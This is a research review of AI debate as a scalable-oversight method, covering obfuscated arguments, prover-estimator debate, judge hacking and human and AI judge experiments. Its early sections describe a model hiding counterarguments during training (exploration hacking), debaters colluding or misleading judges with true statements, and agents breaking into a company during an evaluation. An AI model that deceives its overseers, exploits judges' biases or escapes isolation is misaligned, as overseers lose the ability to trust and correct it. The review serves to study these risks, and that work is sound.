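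| The error rate stays low in use | Training through debate continues during use | Works only where a few errors are tolerable |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Isolation, resets and repeated checks of each paper | Slow sabotage, or coordination between runs |

The first claim is the weakest. A model that aims to hide some strong counterargument from people might never try it during training, so training could never reinforce it. This is exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any guarantee against it "a major gap". Even without bad intentions, training can fail to find an honest winning strategy that exists. Lechner and colleagues found problems on which two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters could learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes.

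The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check the answers directly. The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and has people judge each branch. Debate must reach nearly the same verdicts with a fraction of the work. To show that it can, the sketch relies on a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which one debater divides a claim into sub-claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The verdicts must also be true, which requires people's judgements to be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest things to show.

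The verdicts must also be stable, meaning that slight changes in the inputs do not reverse them, and the sketch offers no evidence that they are. The later protocol of Li and colleagues needs the same kind of stability, but it lets Bob check for it during the debate and gives an honest debater a strategy that works against any opponent. This improves on the theory, but whether typical research questions have stable arguments is still unknown.

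The last two claims depend on each other. If 0.1% of the agent's actions are bad, a run of 5,000 actions should contain about five bad ones. If getting a false result past the checks would take 50 bad actions, the company can tolerate that error rate and correct the model before errors build up. This arithmetic fails if separate runs can coordinate, or if the agent gets out of the data centre. Isolation may be harder to guarantee than it seemed in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Lechner and colleagues cite the incident as a sign of how hard it is to keep AI systems acting in people's interest.

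Buhl and colleagues do not think their argument is strong with current techniques. They also define honesty narrowly, counting a system as honest if its answers are correct, which leaves room for paltering, or misleading readers with true statements. Debating each of the agent's actions, as well as the finished paper, might catch some paltering, but they expect that other methods would be needed to catch a series of small distortions that each look harmless.

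## When could a dishonest debater win?

A dishonest debater can win if its opponent can't find the flaw in its argument, or if the opponent points out the flaw but the judge isn't convinced.

### An error that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and one of them is false. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Bob can only pick a step at random, which gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. To the judge, any single step looks 99.9% likely to be true. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error, so the debate would save the judge almost no work.

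Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this an obfuscated argument. Their team came across it while testing debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters first used simpler tactics, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made each side state definite claims and argue about one at a time. Others used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the team proposed letting the opponent question copies of an AI debater, as doubly-efficient debate later did. The team found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments.

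To build one, Alice picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends each of those points in the same way. If Bob thinks the error is equally likely to be in either half each time, ten splits leave him with 1,024 places to look. Alice's list of expenses also had 1,024 entries, but there Bob could add up each half and see which subtotal was wrong. Barnes and Christiano give examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, where they saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim.

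The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones may look the same. An expert often relies on experience or concepts that a layperson lacks, and has to replace them with many small steps when explaining an answer. A dishonest opponent can then claim that one of the steps is wrong without saying which. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees steps that each seem correct and a dispute about whether there is an error. If each step of a 1,000-step honest argument had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, all the steps would be right only 37% of the time. The judge would need to be almost certain of every step, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that people can reasonably be that certain.

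An honest debater can sometimes explain why an argument is suspicious even without finding the flaw in it. For example, fast tests can show that a very large number has factors without finding any. Alice could deny that the number has factors by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Bob may have no practical way to find the range with a factor in it, but he can tell the judge that finding factors is known to be hard, so his failure to find one is little evidence that Alice is right. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. They found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

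The examples show that people can build such arguments, but not how often those arguments would win. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters could still rely on evasion and ambiguity. It is a greater threat to well-designed debates, where those easier tactics no longer work.

### Betting on the parts

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. This loses much of the benefit of debate, which is that the debaters don't have to spell out most of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps that benefit by giving Bob an easier job than finding the false step. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

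1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the claim in dispute.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few parts that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts. He can link them, for example by saying that exactly one of the ten is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each part true or false, which makes the whole claim come out true or false. Alice gains or loses points depending on how this result compares with Bob's earlier probability.
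5. Alice chooses one part as the next claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

In each round, Alice's score is

$$w\,s\,(v - p)$$

Here *p* is Bob's probability for the claim, and *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The sign *s* is +1 if Alice said *p* was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. The weight *w* grows each round and reaches 1 in the last. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

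Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice says that is too high. Before multiplying by the claim's weight, she gains 0.9 points if the claim turns out false and loses 0.1 if it turns out true. If claims like this one are true 90% of the time, her gains and losses cancel out on average. She comes out ahead on average only when Bob's probability is wrong and she knows in which direction. Alice can also get a small bonus at the start, and her chance of getting it increases with the probability Bob gives to her answer being right.

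Suppose Alice again argues for the false conclusion with 1,000 steps. She divides the argument into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten single steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a 0% chance of being true, and Alice gets no bonus. He says that exactly one of the ten parts is false and gives each of them 90%. After Alice chooses a part, he gives each of its ten smaller parts 99%, and then each single step 99.9%. The judge nearly always finds that the last step is true, which would have won Alice the debate under the old rules. Under the new rules, if she said that 99.9% was too low, she earns only 0.001 points. One time in 1,000 the step is false and she loses 0.999 points, so her average gain is zero unless she knows where the error is.

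### Arguments that are too fragile

A dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a correct argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob gives the conclusion 0%, the ten parts 90% each, and so on, down to 99.9% for each individual step. He is off by 100 percentage points on the conclusion but by only 0.1 on the last step, which is the only place the judge can catch him. Bob will lie if the bonus he denies Alice is worth more than the points he loses there.

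To prevent this, the protocol needs the argument to be stable. If Bob's probability for each part is off by at most ε, the probability for the whole claim must be off by at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

This ρ is the measure of fragility that Li and colleagues use. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most do. For a conclusion that needs all ten of its parts, ρ is 10, because a 10-point error on each part can add up to a 100-point error in the conclusion.

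The designer has to choose ρ in advance, and this sets the bonus, which is 1/ρ⁴ with three rounds of splitting. If ρ is 4, the bonus is about 0.004, and Bob loses only 0.001 by lying to deny it to an honest Alice. If ρ is 10, the bonus is only 0.0001, so the lie no longer benefits him. But training would then need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, about as many as if Bob picked steps at random under the older rules. With ρ at 4, it would need about 64.

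A long mathematical proof fails the condition for any ρ small enough to be useful, because every step matters. The protocol therefore rejects the proof even if it is correct. This is the safer mistake, because an honest Bob can still defeat false claims when the argument is unstable. The paper suggests leaving proofs to software that checks every step and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Alice may also find a more stable argument for the same claim. For example, to show that a program works, she could supply so many tests that her argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

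The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, and it shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs him using a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only if each claim has few parts. For a claim with *q* parts, the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

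### A first test with language models

Training might still produce a capable Bob by other means. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Each debate was about the claim that a given option was correct. Alice and Bob began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked the last claim several times and took the majority verdict.

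Following the theory, Guan and Hou updated Bob more often than Alice so he could adapt to her current strategy. They rewarded Alice for finding claims where Bob's probabilities were wrong and for debates that led to correct answers. They trained Bob directly to reduce his Brier score, the squared gap between his probability and the verdict. This was simpler than the original rules, under which Bob only receives the opposite of Alice's score.

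Neither model learned much. Bob's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and the 1-billion model's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward remained negative or close to zero, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, her sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% even though he had the passage.

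These problems reinforced one another, because poorly related sub-claims made the verdicts noisy, and noisy verdicts gave both models little to learn from. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice, and they call the failure structural. The experiment supports their general warning, but it is weaker evidence that the failure is structural, because small models, shallow debates and an unreliable judge could explain all of the failure. They say that the experiment does not refute the theory. They did not measure obfuscation, so it remains untested whether the protocol stops a capable prover from hiding an error.

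### When the judge is wrong

Prover-estimator debate treats the human judge's final verdict as the truth, so the rules punish an honest Bob when that verdict is wrong. Suppose Bob gives a false claim a 1% probability of being true. Alice knows people tend to believe the claim, so she says his estimate is too low. The judge accepts the claim, and Alice earns 0.99 points. After enough such debates, Bob will learn to predict what the judge believes, and Alice will steer debates towards the judge's misconceptions. This is judge hacking, and it works even when Bob can see exactly what is wrong with Alice's argument.

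The danger comes from systematic errors, which judges make repeatedly and a debater can therefore learn to exploit. There is some evidence of such errors in debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. They found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Of the manipulated debates, the study kept only those that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

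According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued that diverse juries might limit the damage. Simple arithmetic shows why diversity matters. If each of five jurors is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five share the same misconceptions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more jurors like them doesn't lower that rate.

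This arithmetic is too favourable to juries, because a debater trained to win will look for errors that most jurors share. A diverse jury should share fewer errors, so it may protect well against misconceptions held by one profession or political group, or by copies of one AI model, but not against a mistake that nearly everybody makes.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers changing the debate instead of the judge. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The rules let Bob change some of the judge's answers, so Alice needs an argument that survives his changes. If 66 of 99 studies support her claim, Bob can overturn 16 of them and she still has a majority. If she relies on a proof, he can defeat it by changing one step. The idea also favours stable arguments. It works only if errors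 stay rare among the questions that come up in debates, which may be hard to ensure when a dishonest debater helps choose them.

### Can debaters learn the right answers?

Most theorems about debate concern what a judge can certify once a debater has the right answer and a winning argument for it. But a model in training has to learn both from a series of verdicts, and Lechner and colleagues argue that theorists have largely ignored whether it can. They suspect an AI system's advantage over people will come more from facts it has learned about the world than from computing power. If so, theorems that assume debaters already know everything relevant leave out most of the problem.

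In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and Alice gives an answer and one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, so the judge gives the correct verdict whatever Bob replies. If Alice uses the other, the judge accepts whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she starts with a random answer and a random argument, and tries another combination only when she loses.

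One time in four, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. Bob could beat her by disagreeing. If he agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer. Alice never loses, so she has no reason to change it, and the pair are wrong in every round. Averaged over her possible starts, at least a quarter of all the answers are wrong, however long the debates go on.

Bob may agree even when he could win. If his only goal is to keep his losses low in the worst case, he has no reason to prefer one strategy to another, because an Alice who always has the decisive argument beats all of them. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose scoring Bob by his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. A Bob who minimises regret always disagrees here, and Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she finds the right answer. Ordinary training might also avoid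 this problem, since it rewards average wins and Bob would probably learn that disagreeing wins more often. The example still shows that a debater can have a perfect record of wins while its answers are wrong.

Opposed debaters can be wrong half of the time on a problem that cooperating debaters learn after at most one mistake, even when both opposed debaters minimise their worst-case regret. Cooperation also limits the mistakes that a fallible judge can cause. If cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, their expected number of mistakes with a judge who gives *k* wrong verdicts is at most 16*kd*. For example, if *d* is 10 and the judge gives five wrong verdicts, the bound is 800 mistakes. This bound is loose, but it shrinks in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts, which is another reason to want better judges or juries.

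Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look into training debaters to cooperate. In their model, though, cooperating debaters already share the goal of giving correct answers. Developers of language models have to instil that goal using verdicts that may be wrong, and rewarding both debaters together brings back the risk of collusion that Irving and colleagues pointed out.

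## Do people judge answers more accurately after a debate?

Experimenters can use the judge test to measure how good a judge is, which theorists have to make assumptions about. Results since 2022 vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on what evidence the judges could trust.

### Short debates about a text the judge can read

The earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from debate. It used the QuALITY reading test. The researchers hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

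The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers with the story open. They saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and extracts, so adding the arguments did not help. Workers who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

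Neither writer had answered the other, so this was hardly a debate. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to rebut the earlier arguments. The 16 judges, who had all done well in a pilot, had five minutes for each judgement. With only the story and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the pay scheme rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

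Judges who could open the story and already had the most relevant extracts may have learned little from two people disagreeing about what the extracts meant. Poor writing seems a less likely explanation, since two annotators gave the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10 for quality. However, 16 judges are too few to rule out a small effect of debate in either direction.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

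In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters and consultants could read a story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it themselves. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). Some judges did much better than others. The two most accurate got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half got at least 90% right.

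When language models from 2023 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after an AI debate and 80% after AI consultancy. The models quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. They were also much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, so AI consultants were less likely than human ones to mislead judges, and adding an opponent helped less.

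Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the harder QuALITY questions and again hid the story from the judge. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, argued for three rounds, with 150 words per debater in each round. In consultancy, the single model had 300 words per round. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those. The 21 human judges had all passed a test phase. The comparison also included judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

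| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the story get about 89% of the harder questions right, so human judges who saw a debate did nearly as well as if they had read it. In half of the set-ups, judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this did not improve their accuracy. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. When judges were wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes.

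### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested more persuasive debaters, which matters because training on approval makes models more persuasive. To increase persuasiveness without using the right answers, they had one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another, which could not see the story, pick the version most likely to convince a judge.

To measure persuasiveness, they held a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, as chess players have. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first wins with probability

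$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

They then gave each debater two ratings, one for arguing for right answers and one for arguing for wrong ones. When two copies of a model debate each other, the gap between these ratings determines how often the judge is right. If the ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time. If the rating for right answers is 200 points higher, the judge is right 76% of the time, which was the model judge's accuracy in the main experiment.

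Selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in these debates because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, where only one model speaks, it helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right answers, and judges became less accurate.

This is the best early evidence that debate can correct the fault that Wen and colleagues looked for in RLHF. However, the trend comes from model judges, and choosing the best of 16 arguments applies much weaker pressure than training. As Khan and colleagues point out, RLHF had also already made these models inclined to be honest, so a model trying to deceive might have behaved differently.

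### How much the hidden text contributed

Debate raised people's accuracy from 60% to 88%. Consultancy alone raised it by 18 points, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer half of the time, so most of the gain came from hearing from anyone who had read the story and could quote it. The opponent added the other 10 points, the same as the advantage of debate over consultancy with human debaters in 2023. For the model judge, consultancy added 6 points and the opponent added 22.

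These gains were possible because the judges could not see the text and so had little information of their own. Parrish and colleagues' judges could open the story and were right about 75% of the time before reading any arguments, so they had less to gain. The checked quotations probably mattered as much. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. Their result therefore applies to debates in which a trusted source establishes what the evidence says, and the debaters argue only about which parts matter and what they mean.

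Even the 10-point gain may not come entirely from refutation. Two debaters search the story for evidence supporting opposite answers, so the judge sees quotations that a single consultant would leave out.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have opinions about the questions they put to an assistant, unlike questions about an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested debate on claims about COVID-19. People hold strong and conflicting views on the subject, but experts have checked many claims about it against journal articles. The researchers used a model and then their own reading to select 121 claims that are hard to assess, and compared debate with consultancy for people with different prior beliefs. They also tested claims about climate change with AI judges.

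Debate made people more accurate, though the gain was smaller than in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where Carro, Mester and colleagues used a similar design. AI judges that played a person with particular beliefs did better than both people and ordinary AI judges. Nearly everyone has heard a lot about COVID-19, so a debate about it may only remind people of things they once knew.

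Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, exoplanets and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the US government paid for research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to prefer the false statement.

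Each participant first stated a general belief about the subject, and about half of these beliefs were wrong. Participants then chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioning a single copy in consultancy, they chose again. The debaters knew more than the participants, whom the researchers had told not to look anything up. However, the debaters had no text hidden from the participants and no tool for checking quotations.

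After exclusions, the study had 507 participants across five experiments. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy, and the *p*-values are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Experiment | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
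| Debate, later followed by discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, later followed by discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

In the main debate experiment, 19 of the 92 participants changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 changed from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 of 80 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy did not improve, but people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. An assistant that gave convincing but unreliable reasons would have roughly the same effect on its users.

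The 16-point gain is probably too high an estimate. The main debate group started about ten points below the others and below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may just be regression to the mean. Participants in both discussion experiments also read a debate and answered the same question again before any discussion began. Including them gives a smaller but better-supported gain of about 10 points. Accuracy among all 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one.

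59% accuracy is also low for a choice between two statements. Among people in the main group who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. Accuracy rose after debate and not after consultancy, but the two main groups finished only 9 points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance between groups of 80 and 92 people.

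Carro and colleagues claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but their evidence does not support this. For example, a person might read the debate about the ban on supersonic flights and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise has a *p*-value of 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. They argue that people did about as well on the related question as the main group did on the original one. But the uncertainty in that comparison is about 14 points either way, so a large loss of benefit could have gone unnoticed. The debates may have changed how people think about the whole subject, but this experiment was too small to show it.

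### Votes and discussions

Some theorists expect juries to be harder to mislead than single judges. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote as its verdict. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it (*p* = .028). Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%, also a significant gain, though only two more groups were right than under simple voting.

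Voting seems to have worked mainly by averaging out individual mistakes. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is nearly what the groups achieved.

Discussing a debate after reading it did not significantly improve people's accuracy in either of two experiments. In one, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the other, each person discussed the question with two AI models, one for each side, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. Once people had read the debate, discussing it apparently gave them little new information.

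### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges got much less from these debates. The table shows the results for judges without any assigned belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
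| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have got worse, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. It got significantly worse after consultancy (84.38% to 76.56%). Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from well above chance to about chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so a debate could add little to what they knew and might lead them to abandon it. The small models knew less but may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Elasky and colleagues (2026) also found limited benefits for model judges when no text was hidden from them.

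The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, to imitate people with opinions. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. A model that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

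Panels of seven AI judges with these assigned beliefs were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to join the majority, whether or not it was right. In three-member panels of copies that were free to disagree, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the theory that members of diverse juries share fewer mistakes, but the experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personas.

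### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

Carro and colleagues' debaters argued as well as they could, but nobody had trained them to exploit people's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested such exploitation directly in their study of rhetorical tricks. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Both debaters could use only facts from the story, which the judges had not read. Each side gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal.

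The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four tricks and left the other side's text unchanged. The tricks were padding, technical jargon, faulty logic, and anchoring, which here meant building the later argument around the facts the side had presented first. They used each trick equally often for the side accusing the culprit and for the other side. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

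Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a trick and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The estimated shift towards the side with the trick is half that difference, or 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for padding, but none was significant. In the debates without tricks, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so the tricks seem to have helped only the second speakers. However, only 72 people judged the debates without tricks, so this pattern may be due to chance.

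Participants were poor at noticing the tricks. They reported bias in 55% of the debates that contained a trick and 49% of those that did not. Those who correctly named the side with the trick chose that side less often than others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the particular trick clearly protected participants.

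The study's judges found the culprit only about 52% of the time, roughly as often as if they had tossed a coin, and did no better when neither side used a trick. This may be the study's most worrying result, though the researchers say little about it. The debates may still have helped, because the researchers had deliberately picked a plausible innocent suspect and no group judged the cases without a debate. The most confident judges were right less than half of the time. In contrast, Carro and colleagues had found that accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when they kept only the answers of people who were at least 75% sure after a debate.

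### What led judges to the right suspect

Most of Liu and colleagues' participants explained their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Those who relied on a suspect's opportunity to commit the crime were right 41% of the time, and those who relied on a suspect's appearance or behavior were right 29% of the time.

The best example is a story about a stolen diamond necklace. The physical clue was a set of marks in the carpet from pointed heels, which only one guest was wearing. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. Many of the others reasoned that a colonel at the party could have hidden the necklace in his very large coat pockets. But the pockets showed only that he could have hidden it, so he might still have been innocent.

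The overall figure exaggerates the value of physical evidence, because judges rarely cited it in the two hardest stories. In the easiest story, judges who cited it did slightly worse than those who did not (63% against 76%). When a debater used one of the tricks, judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with that debater 69% of the time. All nine judges who pointed to a contradiction in a suspect's account were right, but they were all judging the easiest story.

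The study's finding about speaking order has a similar problem. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But every debate about a given story used the same order, so the two stories in which the truthful side went first may have been easier. Telling these explanations apart would require debating each story in both orders.

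### Small gains and small biases

Together, the two 2026 studies suggest that people can learn from debates between AI models, but so little that style can affect their judgments about as much as substance. Reading a debate made Carro and colleagues' participants about 10 points more accurate, and a trick shifted the judgments of Liu and colleagues' participants by almost as much. If both effects held at these sizes in a single experiment and only the dishonest side used tricks, the accuracy of a judge who would otherwise be right 59% of the time would fall to 50%. The tasks were too different to take this calculation literally.

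In a real debate between two copies of a model, both sides would probably use tricks, and their effects might cancel out. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was about the same with and without tricks because each side used them equally often. Khan and colleagues' results are more hopeful, since judges chose the correct answer more often as both sides became more persuasive. But those judges could rely on quotations that had been verified. Neither 2026 study provided verified quotations, and judges' final accuracy in both was much closer to chance than the 84% and 88% in the earlier experiments.

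Checked evidence is the most plausible single reason for the gap, though it may not explain all of it, because the questions also differed in difficulty. A verified quotation can settle a dispute at once, but a judge without background knowledge who reads two confident statements about supersonic flight has to decide which one sounds better.

Small biases would matter more in training, where they could lead to judge hacking. But Liu and colleagues themselves wrote the tricks into the debates, so their study shows that the judges would reward the tricks, but not that models would discover them through training.

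## When does a debate help a weaker model acting as judge?

Researchers use a weak model judging stronger debaters as a stand-in for a person judging an AI system that knows more than they do. A model can judge thousands of debates in the time a person needs to read a few, and researchers can choose a judge that is clearly weaker than the debaters. The results also matter directly, because developers already use AI judges to score answers in training.

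### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran an early large experiment, with models that are now obsolete, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only advantage was ability.

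Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge answering alone. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. Khan and colleagues had found much the same on one of these tasks. Giving the judge the article helped more than debate did.

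Debate had mixed results on the five text-only tasks without a hidden article. It made GPT-3.5 more accurate (*p* = .037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (*p* = .1), and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose abilities fall between those two, are the fairest test, and their results suggest that debate helped slightly or not at all.

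The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. In half of them the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer chose a reading that made that answer look right.

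### When the model chooses its own answer

An assistant normally picks the answer it defends. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues separately examined the cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen, which they call open consultancy. They did the same for debate, where an opponent still had to argue for the other option.

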